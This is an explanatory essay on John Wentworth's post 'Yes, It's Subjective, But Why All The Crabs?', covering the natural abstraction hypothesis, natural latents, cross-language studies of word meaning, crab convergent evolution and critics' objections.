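# John Wentworth's "Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?" and the natural abstraction hypothesis

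## What does the crabs post argue?

John Wentworth posted *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, a short philosophical essay, on 28 July 2023 to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. His research plan is to understand agency by studying "natural abstractions". He discusses the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

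The essay starts from a common exchange in philosophy, in which someone asks what an agent or a probability is and someone else replies that it's subjective. Here, "subjective" means only that a notion belongs to a mind's model of the world and not to the world itself, much as a contour line belongs to the map and not to the hill. A notion can be subjective without being arbitrary, just as there are good and bad places to draw a contour line.

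An ontology is the set of concepts and categories a mind uses to divide up the world. Convergence happens when different minds arrive at the same concept, or nearly the same one. Wentworth asks why people converge so much on concepts that, he admits, exist only in their heads.

He had set out a larger claim two years earlier. An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict what the gearbox will do needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that some abstractions are such that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use them. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split it into three parts:

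- Most physical systems have short summaries that suffice for predicting what happens far away from them.
- These summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of mind, not only human ones, learn approximately the same summaries.

In the crabs essay, Wentworth discusses agreement between people and does not argue for the natural abstraction hypothesis by name. We would expect such agreement if the hypothesis were true, but people are only one kind of mind, and the third part of the hypothesis is about many kinds.

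### The crab analogy

Crab-like bodies have evolved several times among crustaceans, a pattern called carcinisation. Wentworth imagines an early biologist who knows about evolution but little else. The biologist sees all these crabs and guesses that they share an ancestor. Common ancestry would explain why they look alike, so the biologist would be puzzled only by deep differences between them.

Genetic sequencing might then reveal that two crabs build the same shape by entirely different genetic means, or that mutations with no effect on function differ between the two species by more than the supposed time since their split would allow. Either finding would force the biologist to accept that the crabs come from separate lineages. This explains the differences, but it makes the similarity, which common ancestry had easily explained, very surprising.

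The biologist's background assumption changed, and that changed which facts need explaining, even though the crabs stayed the same. This reasoning shows only that someone who accepts separate lineages needs to explain the resemblance, and it doesn't tell the biologist why crabs converge.

### Agents, dice and words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a method of prediction called the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On this view agency is a way of modelling things, which would explain why people see it differently. Wentworth, for example, sometimes sees a person as planning towards a goal and sometimes as following a script, and another observer may see the same person the other way round.

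But people mostly agree: "Humans yes, rocks no." They also largely agree on what counts as evidence. Wentworth's example is an essay called *Bottlecaps Aren't Optimizers*. He thinks its argument is broadly the right kind, even for a reader who finds its main claim surprising. This agreement about evidence is the stronger part of the case, because people could agree about rocks just by having learned the same list, but a list wouldn't help them weigh an argument about something new. Wentworth thinks Dennett's intentional stance is correct but incomplete.

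One LessWrong commenter objected to an earlier step in the argument, writing that disagreement about a thing does not show that it is subjective. People once argued over whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and heat turned out to exist regardless of how anyone modelled it. The commenter suggested that agents may be like oranges, which contain the same molecules regardless of who is looking. Wentworth replied "Yup, exactly" to the suggestion that such notions are useful because of facts about the world, so the two seem to disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Wentworth calls the concept subjective but readily accepts that it corresponds to something outside the mind.

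Wentworth treats probability the same way. Frequentists define the probability of an event as how often it occurs in an experiment that can be repeated independently many times. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which depends on a person's model and information. Wentworth sides with the Bayesians, partly because they don't have to explain what it means that an experiment "could be" repeated when nobody repeats it. But the Bayesian definition doesn't explain why people agree that a die comes up 2 about one time in six.

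His clearest example is the anti-inductive model, on which the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. The rules of probability allow this model. Suppose the sun has risen on *s* of the last *n* mornings. A classic inductive rule puts the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Swapping successes and failures gives an anti-inductive rule, which puts it at (*n* − *s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a hundred sunrises in a hundred mornings, the first rule gives 101/102 and the second gives 1/102. Both rules are consistent because each assigns a probability to every possible sequence of mornings, and those probabilities add up to one. Each new sunrise moves the two predictions further apart, so more evidence won't bring people who use the different rules into agreement. The anti-inductive believer is wrong every day and takes each failure as further support.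 Subjective Bayesianism allows people to reason this way, but hardly anyone does.

Wentworth relies most on the example of ontology, or how people divide up the world. He calls convergence "the central empirical fact about ontologies", though he acknowledges that cultures differ, mentioning Arctic words for snow and the way Polynesian navigators thought about the stars. His evidence is that people can talk to each other at all. There are vastly many ways to divide up the world, so whenever a listener understands a speaker, both must be using the same one or nearly so. Small children can also basically work out what a word means from one to three examples, far too few to rule out the alternatives. Wentworth infers that most of the convergence comes from unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in what one observes without anyone labelling them.

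But speakers can coordinate without holding the same concepts, as *Avoiding Conflict* argues. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) cite William Labov's finding that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagree most about unusual examples. Two people who draw the line differently could eat together for years without noticing, as long as their dishes were ordinary. They do agree about the ordinary dishes, so this doesn't refute Wentworth, but it makes successful conversation a poor measure of how far the agreement extends.

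Wentworth finds the same sequence in many other discussions. Someone asks what X is, someone replies that it's subjective, and someone else grants this but asks why people's notions of X agree so much. He says the answer is usually that the world contains some structure that people with many different goals find useful to recognise. He doesn't characterise that structure, and describes the essay as "about the question, not the answer". The argument therefore shows only that the agreement needs explaining, and it is weaker if people agree less.

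### Two cautions

Wentworth admits that we have to find out case by case how much convergence there is, and that for some words there may be little. He thinks "consciousness" and, unfortunately, "human values" are likely examples, and he points to informal interviews by Andrew Critch, who writes about AI safety.

Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, reported on roughly thirty conversations from 2008 to 2018, mostly with academics in cognitive science, AI, machine learning and mathematics. The conversations typically lasted one to three hours. Critch asked each person to introspect and describe what they were calling consciousness. When someone answered with a near-synonym such as "awareness" or "experience", Critch pushed back, often two to five times. Critch wanted a description of the process and its parts that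 was detailed enough for a programmer, in principle, to check whether another mind had that process.

Critch got seventeen different answers. The two most common, introspection and a sense of purpose, came from about three people each. Others described feeling pleasure and pain, being awake, knowing where one's limbs are, or sensing that symbols have meanings, and one person described the sense of balance. When Critch told people what the others had said, more than 80 per cent of them seemed surprised. Almost everyone valued the thing they had described, and Critch suspects that people use the same word for such different things because each applies "consciousness" to whichever inner experience they value for its own sake.

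Critch acknowledges that he took few notes and reconstructed the counts from memory. More seriously, a commenter argued that "awareness" and "experience" are the most neutral ways of pointing at consciousness, and that ruling them out forced people to fall back on theories of how it works. Another commenter compared this to asking people what stuff was made of before atoms were discovered. They would have given many confused answers while all talking about the same stuff. Critch replied that consciousness is almost certainly a process in the brain, and that people might all have described the same process but instead described coherent and distinct ones.

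The commenters have the stronger argument in this exchange, and Wentworth's second caution helps show why. He writes that people are almost always wrong when they try to define their own words, meaning that their definitions don't match how they themselves use the words. So a test of convergence should ask people for examples rather than definitions.

Critch asked interviewees to describe consciousness. Their answers are some evidence that people disagree about what consciousness consists in, but they don't show whether people disagree about who has it. A test on Wentworth's terms would ask people whether, for example, a newborn, an ant or someone under anaesthetic is conscious, and compare their answers. A reader of the crabs essay added that two people may have the same two concepts and disagree only about which one the word refers to.

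### Do word meanings agree across languages?

The claim about ontology is easier to check, because dictionaries and large bodies of text record how whole populations use words. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from ten language families in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They took translations from a database of northern Eurasian languages and represented each word's meaning with a word embedding, a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs in Wikipedia. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers.

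The measure compares a word's neighbourhood in two languages. For the English word "beautiful" and the French "beau", it starts with the hundred words in the study nearest to "beautiful", which include "colourful" (with a similarity of 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of these three words are much less similar to "beau", at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The two lists of similarities are then correlated, the process is repeated from French to English, and the two correlations are averaged. A word scores near 1 if its neighbourhood looks the same in both languages and near 0 if the neighbourhoods are unrelated. Across 201 Dutch–English word pairs, the scores correlated loosely (0.33) with people's ratings of how similar the translations were.

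Even two bodies of English text do not match perfectly, so Thompson and colleagues compared English with English as a benchmark and got an average of 0.53. Against that, the cross-language scores for some individual words look like this:

| Words | Alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units of time, close kin | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| "food" | 0.42 |
| "wind" | 0.38 |
| "dog" | 0.37 |
| "water" | 0.28 |
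| "move" | 0.14 |
| "feather", "branch" | 0.12 |

Of the 21 domains in the study, quantity, time and kinship aligned best across languages. Household things aligned worst, just below "basic actions and technology" and motion. Words for concrete things aligned no better than words for abstract ones. Languages aligned better when they shared an ancestor, or when their speakers had similar cultures or lived near one another.

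This counts against the idea that agreement should be strongest for natural categories. Feathers and branches are much the same everywhere, while base-ten counting and the twelve-month calendar are human inventions. The words for numbers and months still align well because adopting either system tightly fixes the relations between its words.

Later studies have not settled the ranking. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared 35 languages and found that concrete words agree more across languages than abstract ones. They attribute the conflict with Thompson and colleagues' result to differences in method. They sampled 10,000 words at random and compared each word's relations to both near and distant words, whereas Thompson and colleagues chose words from a short list of domains and compared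 only near neighbours. They also found that languages are more alike in how meanings relate within a cluster, such as foods or body parts, than in how the clusters relate to each other.

The broadest comparison points the other way. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) compared 196 basic concepts across 81 languages and found more agreement in a group that includes numerals, colours, time words and material culture than in words for nature and motion. Overall agreement was slight. The average score was 0.91 with one language model and 0.93 with another, on a scale where 0 means that two languages order the relations between concepts identically and 1 means that the orderings are unrelated. Every group of words still showed more agreement than 2,000 random relabellings, so the agreement is real. But the models' vectors come from words without a sentence around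 them, and Wang and colleagues want the results checked against speakers' judgements.

These results don't really refute Wentworth. All three studies measure which words occur together, while his claim is about what a word refers to. English and French speakers can use their words for "dog" for all the same animals and still write about dogs in different contexts. The researchers could also compare "dog" with "chien" only because lexicographers had already matched them, and Thompson and colleagues chose words that translate readily. A thousand concepts with entries in dozens of languages already amount to a good deal of convergence, which the study takes as given.

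Studies that question people directly come closer to the right test. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had 253 speakers of eight languages rate 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions, including colour, taste, emotion and number. About 66 per cent of the variation in the ratings was common to all participants, and only about 4 per cent was specific to a language. The agreement is striking, but it partly reflects the choice of dimensions, since Fu and colleagues picked ones they expected all human brains to share. When they applied the same 13 dimensions to word embeddings from 53 languages, the average correlation between languages (on a transformed scale) was 0.63, compared with 0.33 for a method based on near neighbours.

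People who share a language also differ in their concepts. Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans to judge similarity, half of them for animals and half for politicians. One question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Participants repeated their own earlier answers 88 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing, but two participants picked at random agreed only half the time. From the clusters in the answers, the researchers estimated that even common nouns each have at least ten to thirty variants in meaning. In a second experiment, people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

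These experiments didn't ask participants to tell a finch from a whale, a question on which one would expect nearly everyone to agree. The convergence that Wentworth finds surprising is safest in cases like this, where people apply ordinary words to ordinary things. Over most of the range of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of other people to share their answer. This should make his readers careful, because much of the essay's evidence for convergence is the everyday impression that people understand one another, and that impression is strong even where agreement is low.

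## What in the world could make people's categories agree?

In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth answered briefly that people with many different goals find it useful to recognise the same structure in the world. A vet, a burglar and a postal worker want different things from dogs, but all of them benefit from being able to recognise one. In later work, Wentworth tries to describe that structure mathematically.

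### Oranges, heat and "hot"

The commenter who compared agents to oranges also contrasted heat, which exists however people model it, with "hot", which depends on how a particular body's neurons are tuned. So if two people disagree about whether the bathwater is hot, no further fact can settle it.

The commenter thinks agency is like heat. People disagree about which things are agents because they haven't yet worked out the concept, much as naturalists before Darwin disagreed about whether dog breeds were separate species. The commenter thinks there are regularities to find, such as that agents take in order from their surroundings and use it to create the kind of order they care about. The commenter also expects "agency" to split into several concepts, so that a borderline case would have most of the ingredients but lack one or two.

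In the comments on *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth replied "Yup, exactly" to a comment, quoting only its passage about why such concepts are useful. He praised the whole comment but didn't say whether agency is like heat or like "hot".

So Wentworth concedes very little when he calls a concept subjective. If temperature is subjective because we use it when we don't know what each molecule is doing, then an orange on the table is subjective too, because nobody knows its exact atomic makeup. The commenter found this odd. Calling agency subjective in this sense doesn't tell us whether disputes about agents have answers.

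Another commenter imagined an ontology with concepts for picking a fruit, carrying food and eating an orange, but none for the orange itself. People who thought this way would get the same nourishment from the same molecules. Usefulness alone therefore doesn't explain why everyone has the noun. An explanation has to show why people divide things up in one useful way rather than another.

### Similar in what way?

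One reader thought the answer was almost self-evident. Useful categories follow clusters of similar things, so nobody would define "dog" as "vacuum or prime number or bar of soap or cheese". The reader drew on an older LessWrong essay, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, which pictures each object as a point in a space with one dimension for every property. Similar objects lie close together. Robins and sparrows form tight clusters near the centre of the birds, and penguins lie further out.

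The same reader pointed out that this reply explains why each of us draws boundaries around clusters, but not why we choose the same clusters. The reader suggested that people agree on different words for different reasons. "Food" may be useful to everyone, while ideas of beauty may come from a mixture of genes and culture. "Awful" once meant full of awe, and people now use it for bad things because everyone else does.

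Clusters also depend on which features we compare. A whale belongs with fish if we sort animals by where they live, but with dogs if we sort them by how they feed their young. The thingspace essay arranges its birds by how similar they seem to humans, so it assumes much of the agreement we want to explain. Another reader replied by quoting Zack M. Davis's essay *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, according to which we can build the space from whatever properties interest us. That is true, but we still need to explain why the same properties interest everyone.

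### How a child learns a word

Wentworth had remarked that small children learn words from very few examples. He and David Lorell turned this into a calculation in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024). Suppose a child sees images of one megabit (a million ones and zeros) each, and that a word could stand for any rule for sorting all possible images into yes or no.

If an image has only two bits, there are four possible images. A rule gives each of them a yes or a no, so there are 2^4 = 16 rules, and it takes four bits to single one out. The child has to hear the answer for every image, because the answers for three of them give no information about the fourth.

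There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for which images a word applies to. Singling out one rule takes 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of candidate rules before they hear it. A child who has already sorted the world into groups only needs to learn which group the word goes with, and one example may be enough.

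The calculation is convincing, but it doesn't explain where the short list comes from. Structure in the world could shorten it, and so could a learning algorithm that all children are born with. For people to understand one another, their lists must also match, so Wentworth and Lorell needed a kind of variable for which they could prove a match.

### Natural latents

Their proposal is the natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is not directly observed but explains what is observed. The standard example in Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, is the temperature of a gas in a closed container, once it has settled to an even temperature. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the exact states of all the molecules in two small regions some distance apart, and Λ (lambda) is the temperature.

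Mediation is the condition that the observed parts are independent of one another once we know the latent variable:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

If we don't know the temperature, fast molecules in one region lead us to expect fast molecules in the other. Once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the second region by examining the first, because the motion of the gas has scrambled all the other information.

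Redundancy is the condition that we can work out the latent variable from any one of the parts alone:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the calculations that turn the state of each region into a temperature. Each region contains enough molecules that the two calculations give nearly the same answer.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, while many variables satisfy only one. We can usually work out from either region whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees, but this variable fails mediation, because each region still carries information about exactly how warm the other one is. The temperature together with the position of every molecule in the first region satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because we can't find those positions by examining the second region. The temperature alone satisfies both conditions, because it contains what the regions have in common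 and nothing else.

### When can one mind translate another's concepts?

The 2025 theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Both latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove she has this guarantee if and only if her latent variable also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

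When the conditions hold exactly, we can show that redundancy is enough. Suppose we know the value of Bob's latent variable. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so anything we calculate from *X*₁ alone is independent of anything we calculate from *X*₂ alone. But we can calculate Alice's latent variable from either, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

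The proof that redundancy is necessary is even shorter. Bob may use any latent variable that satisfies mediation, and *X*₁ itself does, because someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁ again. If Bob uses *X*₁, Alice's latent variable must be a function of *X*₁. He could also use *X*₂, so hers must be a function of *X*₂ as well, and redundancy is the condition that both hold.

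Bob might track every molecule in one region of the gas while Alice thinks only about temperature. Anyone with Bob's records could still calculate the temperature. If both use natural latents, each latent can be calculated from the other, and the two differ only the way Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The idea of a natural latent improves on saying that there is "a certain structure" in the world. Whether a natural latent exists depends on the statistics of the observations and how we split them up, not on Alice's or Bob's goals.

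The theorem guarantees that Alice's concept can be expressed in Bob's terms, but not that Bob will form the same concept. His list of molecules contains all the information he needs to calculate a temperature, but he may never do so. In the crabs essay, Wentworth asks why Bob would already have the concept.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal answer. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so an agent that has to predict one part of the world from another, and can't store or transmit everything, should tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so an agent that doesn't want to rely on any single observation should tend to track it. This argument is plausible for creatures with limited memories and unreliable senses, but it isn't a theorem, and they say the question wasn't the main focus of their paper.

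### A trial on iris flowers

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* includes a small test of the idea. The data are the sepal and petal lengths and widths of roughly 150 iris flowers. Lorell ran a standard clustering algorithm on them twice, from different starting points, so Alice and Bob are two runs of the same program. The latent variable is each flower's cluster label.

Mediation holds exactly in each run's model, because the algorithm treats the four measurements as independent within a cluster. The trial used a weaker form of redundancy than the 2025 theorem requires. In the trial, the label must be recoverable with any one measurement missing, while the theorem requires each part to be enough by itself to recover it.

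Uncertainty is measured in bits. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits, close to the 1.585 bits that three equally common labels would carry. Leaving out a measurement lost some information about the label, and leaving out petal width lost the most, at 0.089 bits in the first run and 0.177 in the second. Adding up the losses for all four measurements gives 0.168 bits for the first run and 0.246 for the second. Even with every measurement available, each run was still uncertain about the label by 0.099 bits on average. The proof combines these figures into upper limits on how uncertain we can be about one run's label when we know the other's:

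- First label, given the second: 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits
- Second label, given the first: 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits

They found that 0.222 bits of uncertainty remained in both directions, so knowing either label removed about 86 per cent of the uncertainty about the other.

This is encouraging but doesn't quite confirm the theorem, because the theorem's limits apply only if the two runs make the same predictions about new flowers. They didn't, and Wentworth and Lorell had no way to correct for the difference.

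It was also an easy trial, because both runs used the same algorithm on the same flowers with the same four measurements. The result doesn't show whether a botanist who chose different features, such as scent and colour, would arrive at the same groups.

### Teacups and the choice of features

Wentworth and Lorell's attempt at that problem starts with a teacup, modelled as many particles. The cup keeps its shape, so we can work it out from the particles at any one moment. If the cup moves randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only thing about the early moments that helps predict the much later ones. Shape is therefore a natural latent across times. The cup's motion is a natural latent across particles, because someone who knows the shape and follows one particle can work out where all the others go.

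In this sketch, a noun such as "teacup" refers to a cluster of similar shapes, and a verb phrase such as "free fall" refers to a cluster of similar motions.

Starting here is attractive because Alice and Bob don't need to share a list of features. They only need to agree about which things are near each other in space and time. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that agents agree about this, which is a much weaker assumption than a shared interest in petals.

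The sketch explains only how we pick out an individual cup. To group one cup with others, we have to compare their shapes, which requires knowing which features of a shape matter. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is probably the biggest gap in the model. The sketch also fails when a scene contains several objects, and it doesn't cover adjectives or things that bend.

### What the theorem leaves unexplained

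The assumption of shared predictions is the biggest obstacle to using the theorem to answer the crabs essay. One of the essay's three puzzles was why people agree about probabilities, and the theorem assumes that they do. It doesn't apply to a pair of people if one expects the sun to rise and the other, an anti-inductive believer, doesn't. The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two parts. At best, it helps explain why people who already expect the same things also use the same categories.

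Alice and Bob must also split their observations in the same way, because a natural latent may exist for one split and not for another. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are single rolls of a die that may be loaded in some unknown way. The loading satisfies mediation, since the rolls are independent once we know it, but one roll is far too little data to reveal it.

No other variable works either, so two single rolls have no exact natural latent. Any face can come up with any other, so a variable we could determine with certainty from each roll alone would have to be constant, and knowing a constant wouldn't make the rolls independent.

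If *X*₁ is instead the first 500 of a thousand rolls and *X*₂ is the rest, each batch gives nearly the same estimate of the loading, so the loading is now an approximate natural latent. The die hasn't changed, so a person who thinks in single rolls and a person who thinks in long runs could look at the same table and have different concepts available to them.

The theorem is even harder to apply to agency, the essay's first example, because agents don't divide into parts as obviously as gases, dice, flowers and teacups do. Someone would have to say which observations count as *X*₁ and *X*₂, and then show that "agent" satisfies both conditions.

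### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has a similar aim but allows many latent variables. Each one belongs to the set of observations it helps explain. *A summary of condensation* illustrates this with 36 points in four clusters, which are arranged in two groups. One variable describes the shape that all the clusters share, and separate variables give the centre of each group and each cluster.

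The theory scores a model on any set of observations by adding up the information in all the latent variables that contribute to that set. The total can never be less than the information in the observations, and the score is perfect when the two are equal. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does badly, because accounting for the last point alone requires the information behind every point before it. Abram Demski, in *Condensation and relevance*, compares the result to droplets. Condensation sorts information so that a typical question needs only a small part of it, whereas ordinary compression mixes all the information together.

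If two models both have perfect scores for every set, their concepts correspond. Any latent variable that one model attaches to a set of observations can be calculated from the variables that the other model attaches to the same set or to larger sets containing it. Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents can each be calculated from the other is the special case where each model has a single latent variable for all the observations.

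This is closer to how people think, since we have concepts for spaniels, dogs and animals. But a perfect score requires that any one observation determine every latent variable above it, so it again depends on redundancy. The theory also takes the set of observations as given, so it doesn't explain why two people would divide their experience into the same pieces.

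## Could people agree only because their minds, senses and goals are alike?

Humans are closely related and have nearly the same brains, senses and needs, so a concept could exist only in their minds and still be the same in all of them. In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth instead treats people like crabs from separate lineages, whose resemblance needs explaining.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2024 in the comments on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. He thinks children form much the same concepts as adults before they learn the words, because all humans have almost the same learning algorithm and live in similar surroundings. Wentworth agreed that the concept comes before the word, but that doesn't settle why the concepts match.

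Another commenter imagined that Alice has to find Bob somewhere in the galaxy, and Bob can send her only a few words. He sends "the moon". Alice knows which moon he means because they both come from Earth, and she knows it has only one habitable base, so their shared background makes the short message enough. Children may likewise guess what a word means because they and the adults around them find the same few meanings likely.

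People would agree if the world leads every mind to the same concepts, but also if human brains are simply alike, so their agreement is weak evidence for either explanation. Both could be partly right, since a learning algorithm needs something to learn from. To tell the explanations apart, we'd have to compare minds that are less closely related than human minds are.

### Are crabs close relatives too?

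Wolfe, Luque and Bracken-Grissom (2021), in *How to become a crab*, count at least five separate origins of the crab form. One or two were among the true crabs, and the others produced porcelain crabs, king crabs and the hairy stone crab of southern Australia. But these animals are all decapods, the group of crustaceans that also includes shrimps and lobsters. Their lineages separated roughly 200 to 350 million years ago. A commenter on Wentworth's essay noticed that its photograph appears to show only porcelain crabs, which Wolfe and colleagues count as a single origin.

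A crab has a wide, flat shell and keeps its abdomen folded underneath instead of extended like a lobster's tail. This leaves less for predators to attack and lowers the animal's centre of gravity. But crabs live in almost every aquatic habitat, so it's hard to find one benefit that explains them all. At least seven lineages have lost the crab form, including frog crabs, which burrow in sediment. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the crab body can't be the best shape for every way of life.

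They suggest that the shell and the abdomen may tend to change together. In Scientific American's *Why Do Animals Keep Evolving into Crabs?* (2023), Wolfe compares crustaceans to Lego models and says they "already have the right building blocks". Nobody yet knows whether the separate lineages reused genetic mechanisms from a common ancestor or evolved the shape by unrelated means. Wentworth's question about concepts is similar, since people might agree because their minds, senses and goals are alike, or because even very different minds would form the same concepts.

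Scholtz (2014), in *Evolution of crabs*, argues that we don't need shared constraints to explain why crabs evolved repeatedly. The features of a crab appear in various combinations across the decapods, and slipper lobsters have become crab-shaped too. Sharks and sea urchins have changed shape in similar ways. We call an animal a crab once it has enough crab features, so for Scholtz what a crab is "lies greatly in the eye of the beholder". If he's right, becoming a crab is a smaller change than it looks, and it's less surprising that it happened more than once.

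Biologists also disagree about the animals' evolutionary history and how alike they are. *A comprehensive and integrative reconstruction of evolutionary history for Anomura* (2013) reconstructs a crab-like ancestor for the group that contains king crabs and porcelain crabs, which would mean that some lineages lost the shape and then regained it. Wolfe and colleagues think that ancestor was probably not a crab. *Morphological diversity in true and false crabs* (2024) compares body shapes and finds no further support for convergence. Porcelain crabs overlap in shape with some true crabs, but king crabs mostly differ greatly from true crabs.

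Some of what crabs have in common is inherited. Taniguchi, Inoue and colleagues filmed one animal from each of 50 species of true crab for *Evolution of sideways locomotion in crabs* (2026), and found that 35 moved mainly sideways and 15 mainly forwards. Their evolutionary reconstruction suggests that sideways walking arose only once, about 200 million years ago, and that most of today's true crabs inherited it. King crabs, which evolved a crab-like body separately, walk forwards.

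So one animal can have a shape that evolved repeatedly and a way of walking that evolved once. Similarly, some human concepts could be due to structure in the world and others to similar brains.

### What does the mind contribute?

A reader of the crabs essay thought Wentworth's answer, structure in the world, was incomplete. The reader was sympathetic to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we can't help experiencing things through categories the mind supplies, such as cause. The reader's example was counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise, which we can justify using only by using more of them. Probabilities may have the same problem, since they depend on ideas about what is possible. But the reader thought we can move beyond the concepts we start with, as Einstein did when he began with ordinary space and time and arrived at spacetime.

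In *On the Practical Necessity of the Categories*, Gomes and Stephenson start from Kant's view that we can't know whether all finite rational beings share our forms of sensibility, space and time. They ask whether we can know if all such beings share our forms of understanding. A Kantian could therefore accept Wentworth's assumption that people agree about what is near what, but doubt that it holds for every mind.

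Byrnes's version of the objection is more specific. He doubts that we can characterise human concepts at all except as whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces. He gave a list of words to show this, and Wentworth answered most of it:

| Words | What Byrnes says they depend on | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "behind" | Someone looking from a particular place | May require a certain kind of sense data, but probably not a human brain |
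| "edge", "dappled" | The way human brains process images | Artificial image-recognition networks learned such features too |
| "salient" | A spotlight of attention | Agrees, but thinks we can describe a spotlight without most of the human algorithm |
| "contaminate", "much", "feeling down" | Preferences, social norms, or a comparison of mood with height | Largely concedes |
| "butterfingers" | An analogy with another situation | Concedes, and calls analogy a central part of human learning |
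| "and", "but" | How a listener takes in a sentence word by word | Concedes, but cares only about the sentences they appear in |

Wentworth added that an alien might form our value-laden concepts in order to predict us. But the alien would probably have to model much of the human learning algorithm, and he accepted that Byrnes's point still held. He called the list some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work on natural abstractions.

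His reply about "behind" is convincing, because any creature that sees from one place at a time will find that some things hide others. His reply about "edge" is weaker, because a network could detect edges and still divide up a picture differently from us. Byrnes had said that human vision separates textures from edges in a way that standard image-recognition networks don't.

It is hard to define "salient" without referring to an observer. One commenter proposed that the most salient thing is whichever differs most from a baseline, which any mind could work out. The objection was that someone who had a traumatic encounter with a squirrel ten years ago will find squirrels salient when nobody else does. The commenter replied that squirrels attack at some actual rate, which a better-informed mind would estimate more accurately, but admitted that squirrel attacks also matter to us because we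 care about them and aren't powerful enough to ignore them.

### Do similar pressures produce similar concepts?

Minds with no shared ancestry could still face the same problems. Another reader of the crabs essay compared concepts to convergent evolution, which usually comes from similar selection pressures along with some deeper accidents of history. Storing and changing information takes energy, which puts the same pressure on humans, other animals and AI systems. Minds that store less have an advantage, so they group similar things and ignore small differences.

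The reader thought this might partly explain why we see agents. If we treat a cat as having a goal and a way of pursuing it, we can keep most of our description when it stops chasing one mouse and starts chasing another. The reader acknowledged that this doesn't explain why the world contains things we can describe so compactly.

This supports Wentworth's view more than Byrnes's objection does. Limited memory explains why a mind would want a summary, but a short summary predicts well only if the world has regularities to summarise.

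People also need to understand one another. A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* pointed out that two people in the same room see it from different angles. We may describe the room in terms of objects that anyone could look at because such descriptions help us communicate. A solitary learner whose only goal was to predict its own sensations might organise everything around its own point of view. Wentworth said he hadn't considered this, but thought there was a fair chance that even such a learner would make little use of concepts that others couldn't translate. If the commenter is right, some human agreement comes from our need to communicate and wouldn't extend to a mind that had never had that need.

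### Would pressure matter to someone who tracked one molecule?

Martín Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, published a conversation with Wentworth that links to the crabs essay. Soto began by suggesting that the pressure of a gas is useful to us because we care about large-scale things, but that someone who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it. Wentworth disagreed. He argued that if that person measures the gas now and wants to predict where the molecule will be much later, pressure, temperature and volume still summarise nearly everything in the measurements that is relevant to that prediction.

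The molecules move chaotically, so small errors grow quickly. If each collision multiplied an error by ten, predicting a molecule's position fifty collisions ahead would take about fifty extra decimal places of precision. No instrument is that precise, so caring about the molecule doesn't give this person a better summary than anyone else has.

Soto objected that knowing a gas's pressure doesn't help us locate a particular molecule. We could group the possible states of the gas by pressure or by the molecule's position, and knowing a state's group under one scheme wouldn't help us work out its group under the other. Wentworth replied that we can't choose freely which groupings to track, because our observations limit which states we can tell apart. We can only choose how much more information to discard.

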